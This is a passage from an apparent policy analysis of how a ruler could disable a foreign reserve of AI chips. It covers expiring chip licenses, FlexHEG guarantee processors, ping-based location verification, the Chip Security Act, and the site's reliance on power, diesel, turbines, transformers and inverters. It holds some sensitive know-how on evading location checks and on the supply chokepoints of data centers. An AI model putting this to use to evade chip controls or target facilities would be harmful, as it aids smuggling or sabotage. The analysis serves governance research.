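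A hidden switch is probably the least likely of the three routes, because many people would have to keep it secret for years and using it once would reveal it. China's government has the laboratories to look for one and strong reasons to publish what it finds, so if it continues to report nothing, that would be some evidence that Nvidia's chips don't contain one.

### A harmful update

A ruler can prepare a harmful update in much less time. The ruler orders the chip designer to sign firmware that doesn't run, or runs badly, but the reserve's operator still has to install it. The chip accepts the update because the signature is genuine. If the update also raises the minimum version number, rollback protection, which normally protects the owner, stops the operator from reinstalling the old firmware, and the chip stays disabled.

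A malicious firmware update can reach an air-gapped cluster only if staff bring it in. They can test each update on a few machines first, although a short test would miss one designed to disable chips several months later. After a break with the supplier's government, the safest policy is to install no updates. This leaves security flaws unpatched, which matters less for a closed cluster than for one that serves the public over the internet.

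No one has publicly used an update to disable AI accelerators in this way, but chip companies do release firmware and drivers that restrict what customers can do. Petrie cites the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. He thinks a licensing requirement would probably be simpler to write, because the chip wouldn't have to distinguish between types of work. He estimates that a first version would take three months and a more robust one would take six.

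Petrie also considers how to get owners to install such an update on chips already sold. A government could require it by law, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. An entrencher could use the same pressure while relations were still good. A reserve's operator might then install the restriction voluntarily to get next year's chips.

### Permissions that expire

A cluster's owner can block a remote stop command by unplugging the network cable. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless the authority renews it. To use one, the ruler must already control the key that signs renewals, and the chips must already enforce the permission. Even an air-gapped cluster would then shut down, because its chips stop when the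 permission expires, without needing to receive a message.

Offline licensing is the simplest version. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides it into a license, a meter and a way of throttling the chip. In Petrie's 2024 design these work as follows:

1. At startup, or when its allowance runs out, the chip looks in its memory for an unused license.
2. It checks that the license names this particular chip, has a higher number than any license it has used before, and carries the regulator's signature.
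3. It records the license as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down with the chip's clock. At zero the chip stops and looks for another license.

Petrie's sample license allows a chip to run for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, or about a week at 1.7 gigahertz. The owner of an air-gapped cluster would email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and carry the licenses into the cluster as small files. The regulator could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. Since each license is for one chip, an entrencher could cut off the reserve without affecting anyone else's chips.

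A chip without a license could slow down instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. The nearest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which keeps some features of a processor locked until the customer pays for them.

Firmware licensing might not stop a reserve from running, because someone with physical access and the right equipment may be able to bypass the checks. Petrie expects this to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later design meant to prevent such bypasses. It would scatter thousands of tiny circuits across each chip, each controlling an essential operation and needing its own permission. Each circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000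 of them would fill about 0.5 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

The two designs also differ in whether owners can prepare for a shutdown by stockpiling unused licenses. The 2024 version makes this possible. Petrie treats it as a form of cheating and suggests that regulators demand proof of use before issuing more licenses. In the 2025 version, each circuit generates a fresh random number and accepts only a license made for that number, so owners can't build up a stockpile.

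#### How a cluster runs down under 90-day permissions

Suppose a reserve has 10,000 accelerators that each need a new permission every 90 days, and the ruler stops all renewals on day 0. If no chips break down and all of them last renewed on the same date, the whole reserve will stop on a single day between day 0 and day 90.

The renewal dates are more likely to be spread out. If each chip renews only when its permission expires, the time left on day 0 ranges from 0 to 90 days, and the number of chips still working on day *t* is 10,000 × (1 − *t*/90). An operator who renewed every chip once a month would have at least 60 days left on each. If the operator had also managed to store a spare 90-day license for every chip, each would run for another 90 days.

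| Days after renewals stop | Renewed at expiry | Topped up monthly | Renewed at expiry, with one spare license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 6,667 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 60 | 3,333 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 75 | 1,667 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 135 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the whole period, the three clusters do as much work as the full 10,000 chips would in 45, 75 and 135 days. A training run that needs 8,000 chips at once has to stop or shrink after day 18 in the first case, but a service that answers users' requests can continue on fewer servers almost to the end. With the RAND fallback, the cluster would level off at the equivalent of 100 working chips instead of falling to zero.

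If the permission limits the amount of work rather than the number of calendar days, the operator can ration it. The first cluster has 450,000 chip-days left on day 0, enough to run 1,000 chips continuously for about 15 months. But in Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance resets to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a single blackout after renewals stopped would shut down every affected chip.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

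Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would do more than switch a chip on and off. Their main purpose is to let states prove to each other how they are using AI chips without revealing their secrets. David Dalrymple originally developed the idea, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the three 2025 reports that set it out.

Each accelerator would share a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It monitors the data and instructions going in and out, and can sign statements about them. A group of these processors could add up their records and certify, for example, that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without disclosing the model or the exact amount.

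The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking training runs above a certain size or requiring an operating license from a government. To keep the rules current, it could block the accelerator unless the owner installed a newly signed update about every three months. A FlexHEG cluster would then be on much the same schedule as the 90-day example.

The enclosure protects all this from the owner. If its sensors detect tampering, it erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the accelerator by altering thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that no one could trigger it remotely. But Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

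#### Safeguards against abuse by one state

In the FlexHEG reports, Aarne and Petrie describe the danger of a hostile government secretly getting around the restrictions on its own chips and then refusing to sign updates for everyone else's. A ruler trying to entrench their power would want to do the same.

The first proposed protection is to require several major states to sign any change to the rules. A ruler then couldn't add a restriction alone, but could veto an update that others needed. The proposal therefore also lets fewer states, perhaps only one, extend the current rules. A reserve could then keep running as long as one friendly government held a signing key. But a state could also agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers.

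Operating licenses raise the same problem. If *n* governments hold keys and a license needs *k* signatures, a group that controls *n* − *k* + 1 keys can block renewals. With five governments and a requirement for all five signatures, one entrencher can shut down the reserve. If three signatures are enough, three governments have to refuse, and if one is enough, all five do. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one signature as a way to prevent abuse. But that also lets any one government license smuggled chips, so states that mainly worry about smuggling will want a higher *k*. Petrie's 2025 off-switch paper recommends that several parties approve each use of the keys, which protects against theft but makes a cutoff easier.

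Another safeguard is a baseline ruleset, which guarantees a minimum of computing even after the chip's permission expires. It might allow small clusters, or models that the authorities had once approved as safe. A reserve could then keep running an approved model but probably couldn't train a large new one. According to the reports, this would be very hard to build into early versions, partly because nobody could reliably fix a loophole later.

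FlexHEG's designers would also publish the design and let rival states watch the factories. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Petrie and Aarne note that a compromised processor could then lock the device by disagreeing with the other. With three processors, the other two could outvote the compromised one.

The simplest protection is to build the chips without a way to disable them remotely. Petrie and colleagues think the best way to preserve the privacy and freedom in Dalrymple's original vision is probably to use FlexHEG only for verification, with no forced updates. An entrencher could still demand reports from the reserve and threaten its owner, but the chips would keep working.

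### Export enforcement and the inherited switch

Export controls do little once a chip has shipped, and supporters of licensing want to close that gap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that disables a chip if its license expires, if someone tampers with it or if it moves to a forbidden place. The aim is to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, not to achieve perfect security. Petrie adds that licensing might let companies sell to customers whom the rules now exclude, because the government could withdraw permission later.

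The other argument is that governments might want to halt dangerous AI work quickly, including on chips they had lost track of. For example, a laboratory might find that a common training method produced models able to help make biological weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "pause button" for this purpose.

A government that takes over the licensing office also gets its keys. Most of the technical work tries to stop owners from forging or avoiding permissions, but the risk for a reserve held abroad is that the real licensing office might refuse a valid request. Petrie's 2025 paper aims to stop outsiders from using the circuits to block legitimate work, but it leaves open who decides what is legitimate. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states won't accept a foreign government having the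 power to turn off their computers.

Shared control might in principle help the reserve's owners, because if the entrencher's own chips also needed foreign signatures, other governments could refuse to renew them. But a ruler with a domestic chip designer has the engineers who know the hardware best, and could in time make chips without the restriction. The reserve's owners would find it harder to get that expertise or make such chips.

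A strict FlexHEG treaty could outlaw the reserve of chips that a group might keep to prepare for a future tyrant. Such a group would want powerful chips that lack the FlexHEG mechanism, and Aarne and Petrie want inspectors to look for secret stockpiles of those chips because a state could use them to evade the rules.

A license that one state can withhold is therefore a poor choice for anyone building a reserve, because a cluster that might have run for years without its supplier would run for only a few months. A license that any one of several independent governments can renew would be a better choice, but only if at least one of them would defy the entrencher.

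### How close the designs are to use

The reviews agree that the more secure versions will take time to develop. Ansari's April 2026 review classes hardware off-switches, hardware-enforced licensing and FlexHEG verification as "requires R&D," meaning they look technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It gives remote disablement the same technical rating but rates it politically "speculative," the lowest rating on the scale. It also rates control of training runs through several parties' signatures as speculative. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes research on hardware licensing as nascent.

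The estimates differ mainly because some designs need new chips and others don't. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one form of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Adding it would take physical work on each machine, which a reserve's owner could refuse. Petrie thought in 2024 that licensing by firmware alone could be ready within a year. An entrencher short of time would probably choose this version, but would still have to persuade the reserve's owner to install it.

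Petrie and Aarne estimate that building mechanisms into the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts. Chips already in a reserve would be unaffected, and the operator would not have to decide whether to accept chips with the mechanisms until it bought replacements.

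## Verifying where chips are, and what that makes possible

Location checks are much closer to general use than licensing is. Nvidia already has software that can estimate where a chip is, and in early December 2026 Congress was preparing to require some kind of location check on advanced AI chips sold abroad. The checks are meant to catch smugglers who take chips to China. An entrencher who inherited the system could use it to look for an offshore compute reserve, but would still need a way to stop any chips they found from running.

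### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification works out how far away a chip could be from how quickly it replies to a message. It relies on remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key in its hardware to prove its identity to a distant party. That party runs a landmark server, a trusted server at a known place. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
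2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip replied, and since the number was new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a signal takes *t* milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, it has covered at most 200*t* kilometers, so the chip is no more than 100*t* kilometers from the server.

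If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 800 kilometers. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away at its nearest point, but not Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 kilometers away.

The real distance is usually shorter than the limit, because the chip needs time to compute its signature, routers along the way add small delays, and cables rarely run straight. If all this took 3 of the 8 milliseconds, the chip would be within 500 kilometers. But the server's operator usually can't tell how much of the time went on travel, so they can only safely conclude that the chip is within 800 kilometers. Since delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, a ping can rule out that the chip is beyond the limit, as Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification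 is the new export control battleground*.

The figure of 200 kilometers per millisecond applies only to fiber. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300, so a chip with a very direct microwave link could be almost 1,200 kilometers away and still reply in 8 milliseconds. Mainland China would remain out of range in this example, but a check with less margin could fail.

Each extra landmark server adds a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Light travels 20 miles through fiber and back in about a third of a millisecond, so this accuracy requires nearby servers and almost no unexplained delay.

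*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that these measurements can show fairly easily that a chip is not in a forbidden country, and it recommends adding this ability to chips as soon as possible. Using the measurements to find a chip that could be anywhere is harder and still has unsolved problems. It is therefore easier for an entrencher to check whether chips are still at their registered site than to find a hidden reserve. Searching for a hidden reserve also requires landmark servers across much of the world.

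### Evidence on accuracy and cost

Avellar and Grunewald report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that a rudimentary version of location verification has already worked on Nvidia's H100. They also report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, which times messages to servers that Nvidia runs and will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. The prototype is good evidence that existing chips can support location verification, but weaker evidence that the method works when a chip's owner is trying to cheat.

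Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The IAPS paper estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Either sum is tiny for a government or for Nvidia, so cost would not deter an entrencher or stop other governments from running their own landmark servers.

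Pings are much less precise than the location methods in an ordinary phone, but they are harder to fake. The IAPS paper compares them as follows:

| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPS satellites | 3 to 100 meters | Equipment to fake the signal costs about $200; reception can be poor inside a data center |
| Nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi | 50 to 500 meters in cities | Relies on insecure public networks; usually needs an added antenna |
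| Pings to landmark servers | 10 to 1,000 kilometers | Needs many secure servers in the right places |

The most thorough comparison is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained the study in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and applied this test to five categories:

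- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends in chips for checking
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and pings

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each of the two remaining methods and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. These results depend on assumptions about smugglers, and most of what researchers know about smugglers comes from those who were caught. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations. According to a summary on CSET's *export controls* page, the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical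 inspections.

Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in checks, one of the methods that CSET rejected, as highly effective. An inspector picks chips at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. They acknowledge that an owner could send in a replica or move a serial number to another chip. In-person inspections are also vulnerable to fakes. A 2026 US indictment alleges that smugglers showed visiting inspectors dummy servers.

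An entrencher would have a different reason to prefer pings. Inspectors need the host government to let them in, and a government sheltering a reserve would probably refuse. The reserve's operator could also ignore a request to mail in chips. Pings need only an internet connection and software that the operator may have installed years earlier to satisfy the supplier.

### How a check can fail

An owner can try to hide a chip's location by slowing its replies, for example by sending them on a roundabout route. This makes the limit on the chip's distance too loose to be useful, but it can't make the chip seem nearer than it is. To do that, the replies have to travel faster than the checker assumed. The IAPS paper warns that dark fiber, meaning private cable without the congestion and detours of the public internet, could make this possible if the checker's estimate assumes ordinary internet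 delays. The paper says such tricks would probably be impractical on a large scale for most non-state groups, particularly if a central registry records where each chip should be.

Pings also can't locate a chip that isn't switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips in transit or in a warehouse can't reply, so nobody would notice a diversion at that stage until the chips were due to come online.

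A reserve that has already broken with its supplier can simply stop replying to location checks, whereas a smuggler who wants to keep buying chips has to fake a permitted location. An air-gapped cluster stops replying automatically. However, the IAPS paper lists chips that stop reporting among those that regulators should investigate. If 10,000 chips in one country stop reporting in the same week, the entrencher can guess what happened and already has their last known location.

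If a reserve bought its chips openly, much of this information already exists. Export licenses, shipping records and warranty registrations show where the chips first went. Pings would add evidence of whether they are still there and how many are running. A lasting change in the round-trip time can be a sign that chips have moved, but it can also mean that the data center changed its internet connection. To stay hidden, such a reserve would have to move its chips after delivery and keep them disconnected from then on.

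The landmark servers are another weak point. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who controls a server can falsify its timings. They have outside attackers in mind, but an entrencher who controls the company that runs the servers could do the same. The company might report that a reserve in Malaysia had moved its chips to a forbidden country, which would give the entrencher a legal pretext for cutting the reserve off. The reserve's owners would find the report hard to disprove unless somebody else's servers had timed the same chips.

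### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, began in 2025 as an optional tool for customers. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), it lets them see their GPUs across different sites, monitors the hardware's health and uses cryptography to check that the GPUs are genuine and unaltered. It also uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

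On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. The software would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. OpenAI's Abilene site alone is estimated to have about that many, so the software does not cover most of the world's chips. The new requirement would not apply to a reserve that a government or university ran for itself, unless Nvidia extended it.

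A reserve's operator might accept the software anyway. The US government had just introduced license requirements for chip exports to several countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, when Martin asked a server company with customers in the region about Nvidia's plan. Its head of global sales said that if promising to use the tool helped his customers get chips, "by all means, we're going to do it." An operator who reasoned the same way would be sending data on the cluster to Nvidia long before any break.

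The software can't control the chips. The part that customers run is now open-source, so their engineers can check what it sends. They could also remove it if relations broke down, though Nvidia might respond by ending support. A ruler could still order Nvidia to hand over everything it had already collected.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would write location checks into US law. The bill was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

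Pings are only one way to comply. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the text explicitly allows periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Companies could also attest to where their chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among these. Rehman complains that the deadlines are too long and that "periodic" inspections may give an owner time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

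In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America, Rep. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could do the tracking. Foster has an interest in saying so, and he conceded that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe.

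The Chip Security Act is now close to passage. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for it and other chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of December 4, the leaders had agreed to include the act but had not released the text of the package, so Congress had not yet voted on it.

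It is therefore too early to say whether the bill's clause against requiring kill switches will survive. Faisal's account of the deal doesn't mention the clause. He describes the act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, neither of which involves disabling a chip. The clause would help a reserve mainly by keeping off-switches out of chips sold while the law was in force. An entrencher could later repeal it, but would then have to get new firmware onto chips that had left the factory without a switch.

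The bill's supporters say it would not create a government surveillance system, because companies would hold the location data and notify officials only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This arrangement would constrain an ordinary government but would do little against an entrencher, who could demand the data from any domestic company.

### From a known location to a shutdown

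An entrencher who has found the reserve still has to take a further step to shut it down. The possible steps vary a good deal in how fast they work and whose help they need.

The easiest option is to deny the reserve updates and support. The chip designer could compare the chips at the site with its sales records and refuse them firmware, technical help and warranty repairs. With attestation, a download server could check each chip's identity and refuse only the reserve's chips. But the harm would build slowly, and the reserve might get ordinary driver software from a friendly customer, since the same driver usually works on every chip of a given model.

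Pressure on the host could work much faster. The entrencher only has to know which country the chips are in, and pings provide about that much detail. Signed replies from thousands of chips on the host's territory would make it harder for the host to deny having a reserve. The entrencher could then threaten to impose sanctions, or to stop chip sales to all the host's companies, unless the site closed. If the host gave in, it could cut off the electricity the same day. Because this kind of pressure needs no special feature in the chips, it is probably the most serious of these threats to a reserve that exists today.

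An entrencher might also sabotage or bomb the site. Even at its best, a ping only narrows the location to a circle with a radius of 20 miles, or about 3,200 square kilometers, so the attacker would need satellite images, electricity records or an informant to find the building. A large data center is hard to hide from those sources even without pings, and Iran didn't need pings to hit Amazon's facilities in March 2026. Location checks would help an attacker more in finding a small reserve of chips in ordinary-looking buildings, or a reserve that had been moved.

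#### Chips that restrict themselves

The remaining step is to make a chip stop working if it can't verify that it is in a permitted place, which would turn location verification into a kill switch. The IAPS paper calls this "region locking" and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region. A milder version would slow the links between chips, which would hurt training much more than inference.

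This would require more than the check described above, because an ordinary ping gives the landmark server information about the chip without changing how the chip runs. A region-locked chip would also need firmware that restricts it when it doesn't receive signed confirmation of its location. The entrencher could then stop the reserve by having the landmark servers stop replying to its chips. The whole reserve would stop within a day if the chips needed daily confirmation, but if they needed it only every 90 days, the reserve would run down on the same schedule as one with 90-day licenses.

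In one respect, region locking would be harder on a reserve than offline licensing would. Staff can carry a license file into an air-gapped cluster on a memory stick, but a location check needs a live connection because it measures how quickly the reply to a ping arrives. The reserve would have to either shut down or stay connected to the landmark servers, which would keep showing the entrencher roughly where it is.

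Region locking is still a proposal, and the IAPS paper leaves the details to other researchers. The danger is that a government could later add it to a system that at first only verified location. Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to introduce pings through a firmware update, and the same companies would sign any later update that made the chip's operation depend on the ping results. A reserve's operator could refuse that second update, but would have less choice if new chips came with the restriction built in.

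#### Anonymous pings and shared landmark servers

The reports on FlexHEG, proposed hardware for proving how an owner uses AI chips, note that whoever runs the landmark servers could abuse them in this way. They suggest two remedies: anonymous pings and landmark servers run by several states.

Anonymous pings would not identify the chip to the server. The chip's guarantee processor could measure its own distance from the server and apply the location rule itself. To cut off the reserve, an entrencher would then have to stop replying to everyone in the area, including customers the entrencher wanted to keep. This gives less protection if the reserve is the only large cluster nearby. The server might also identify the reserve's chips by the network address their messages came from. A relay would hide the address, but the added delay might make the chip look too far away.

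Anonymity also defeats some purposes of location verification. A regulator who can't tell which chip replied can't find a missing one or count the chips in a country. The method suits chips that enforce a rule on themselves, but the Chip Security Act is meant to produce leads about particular diverted chips, so American officials would probably insist on identifying each chip.

If several states run landmark servers, another state's server can keep replying after the entrencher's servers stop. As with shared licensing keys, this helps only if the chips accept confirmation from any one state. The server also has to be close to the chip. If a chip must be within 800 kilometers of an approved server, an ally's server 3,000 kilometers away can't confirm its location, because a round trip over fiber takes at least 30 milliseconds and the chip needs a reply within 8.

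The best place for a friendly landmark server is therefore the host country, and the cost estimates suggest that even a small state could afford one. But the other states would have to trust the server, and a host that controlled it could falsify its timings to hide smuggled chips. That gives governments that mainly want to stop smuggling a good reason to leave the host's server off the approved list.

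## Electricity, cooling and network links

Even a chip with no off-switch and no license to renew stops when the power fails. But a distant ruler will usually find electricity harder to cut off than a cloud account, because the power plants, the wires and the people who run them are in the host country. The ruler would have to restrict the host's imports, which for most countries include fuel and heavy equipment, and for some also electricity.

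A foreign supplier can stop delivering something the site uses every day, such as diesel. It can refuse to send a part after a machine breaks. If the machine has a remote connection, the supplier may also be able to switch it off. The main danger differs from one supply to the next:

| Supply | Main suppliers | Typical wait | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | The host's utilities, sometimes a neighboring country | 5 to 10 years for a new connection in many places | Loss of imported power or fuel |
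| Diesel and natural gas | Many producers and refiners | Days to weeks by sea | Interrupted deliveries |
| Transformers | Hitachi Energy (Switzerland, Japanese-owned), Siemens Energy (Germany), HD Hyundai Electric (South Korea), TBEA (China) | 2 to 3 years | No spare when one fails |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova (US), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan) | About 5 years | Lack of fuel or parts |
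| Backup generators | Caterpillar and Cummins (US), Rolls-Royce (UK, with German factories) | 1 to 2 years for large units | Lack of fuel |
| Batteries and inverters | CATL, BYD, Huawei and Sungrow (China) | Months | Remote access by the maker |
| Cooling equipment | Vertiv and Carrier (US), Schneider Electric (France), Daikin (Japan) | Months to a year | Lack of parts |
| Submarine cables | SubCom (US), Alcatel Submarine Networks (France), NEC (Japan), HMN Tech (China) | Weeks for a repair, years for a new cable | Cuts and slow repairs |

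The waits for grid connections, transformers and turbines come from *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The other waits are rough industry figures and vary with size and country.

### Grid power and imported fuel

A grid's exposure to a supply cutoff depends mostly on what its power plants run on. Norway gets most of its electricity from its own rivers, while Singapore generates about 95 percent of its electricity from imported natural gas. Some countries also import electricity, though they can sometimes replace lost imports from other sources. When Russia stopped selling electricity to Finland in May 2022, Finland replaced the lost supply, which had covered about a tenth of its demand, with electricity from Sweden and its own plants.

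The 2026 war with Iran took a great deal of fuel off the market at once. Strikes badly damaged facilities at Ras Laffan, the center of Qatar's gas industry, and the state producer declared force majeure, meaning it could not meet its contracts. The partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz then delayed shipping. Evans (2026), *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*, covers the International Energy Agency's assessment of the crisis.

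A shock that large hurts every importer, so it is a poor way to target one data center. Oil and gas have many sellers, and a host that loses one can bid for another's cargo. To cut off a single country's fuel, an entrencher would probably need a naval blockade, or sanctions that deterred shippers and insurers. Many hosts would also have time to respond, since IEA members that are net oil importers must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports.

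Limits on the grid matter more if the reserve loses its site, because moving the chips to another building could mean waiting five to ten years for a new connection. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centers, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Developers will never build many of those projects, but the requests still lengthen the queue. A second site with a working connection would be a valuable precaution, even if half empty.

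### How long a site can run on diesel

A site that draws 100 megawatts, including its cooling, uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns about 37 percent of that into electricity, or 3.7 kilowatt-hours. If the site loses the grid and runs entirely on diesel generators, it would burn roughly 650,000 liters a day (2,400,000 kilowatt-hours ÷ 3.7), or about 20 tanker trucks' worth.

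Data centers typically store enough fuel for one or two days at full load, and some store enough for three. With two days' supply, this site would start with 1.3 million liters. Its operator could make the fuel last longer by shutting down most of the chips. At 25 MW it would last 8 days, and at 10 MW about 20. Based on estimates for OpenAI's site in Abilene, 10 MW would power roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That is too few to train a leading model, but they could run one that is already trained.

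Running at full load for 90 days would take about 58 million liters of fuel, enough to fill 23 Olympic swimming pools. A commercial data center has no reason to store that much, but a government might. The site would burn about 4,100 barrels a day, which would add less than 1 percent to demand in a country that uses 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The host could probably keep the site running through a long shortage if it was willing to put the site ahead of other users, although voters who were short of gasoline might object.

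The generators are a smaller problem. Manufacturers design most backup units for occasional use, and one that runs around the clock needs fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours, but these are cheap and easy to store. Many independent mechanics can also service a diesel engine, whoever made it.

### Turbines and transformers

Gas turbines are better suited to long periods off the grid, as long as their gas supply continues. The largest data center to use on-site generation as its main supply, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then scaled back when a 150 MW grid connection came online. The IEA estimates that a site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 percent extra generating capacity to provide reliable power as its load varies, so a 100 MW site would need 130 to 170 MW of equipment.

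Three companies control more than 70 percent of gas turbine production, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports backlogs of 116 gigawatts at GE Vernova, 69 at Siemens Energy, and 35 for Mitsubishi's large turbines. GE Vernova is now scheduling deliveries for 2031. A Mitsubishi executive described a similar five-year wait in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

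An entrencher who controlled one of these manufacturers could have it quote the reserve a delivery date six years away instead of announcing a ban. Because of the queue, outsiders would struggle to prove that the delay was political. But the three companies are headquartered in three different countries, so blocking a purchase altogether would take help from other governments. A turbine already on the site would keep running, but after roughly three years of continuous use it would need a major inspection and new parts for its hottest sections, and those parts often come from the original manufacturer.

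Transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another, often last for decades. Cutting off the supply of new ones would have no effect until one failed, but the site could then lose much of its power for two or three years. Keeping a spare on site solves most of the problem. Transformers are in short supply partly because the whole industry lacks specialized steel and skilled workers. Still, companies in Europe, Asia and North America all make them, so no single government can deny them to a buyer.

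Newer data centers may depend more on China. As server racks draw more power, designers want to replace the usual 400-volt alternating current with 800-volt direct current, which needs thinner copper cables and wastes less power in conversion. The new design relies on special semiconductors to control the voltage. According to the IEA, China provides 99 percent of the refined gallium for one type and controls about half the supply of another type, which is made from silicon carbide. Governments have already restricted trade in some of the minerals involved. A reserve that kept the older design would be less efficient, but its operator could buy replacement parts from more countries.

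### Batteries and Chinese inverters

Batteries power a data center for the seconds or minutes before its generators start. They also smooth out demand in an AI data center, where thousands of chips starting and pausing together can change the site's load by tens of megawatts in less than a second. Swings that large would be especially hard to handle at a site running on its own generators.

China has about 99 percent of the world's capacity to make lithium iron phosphate batteries, the most common type for stationary storage. If Beijing banned their export, a reserve's existing batteries would keep working for years. Its owners could also buy other types of lithium battery from South Korea or Japan at a higher price.

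Remote access could do harm much sooner. Inverters convert direct current from batteries or solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses, and manufacturers build them with remote access for updates and maintenance. Utilities usually install firewalls to stop the inverters from communicating directly with China.

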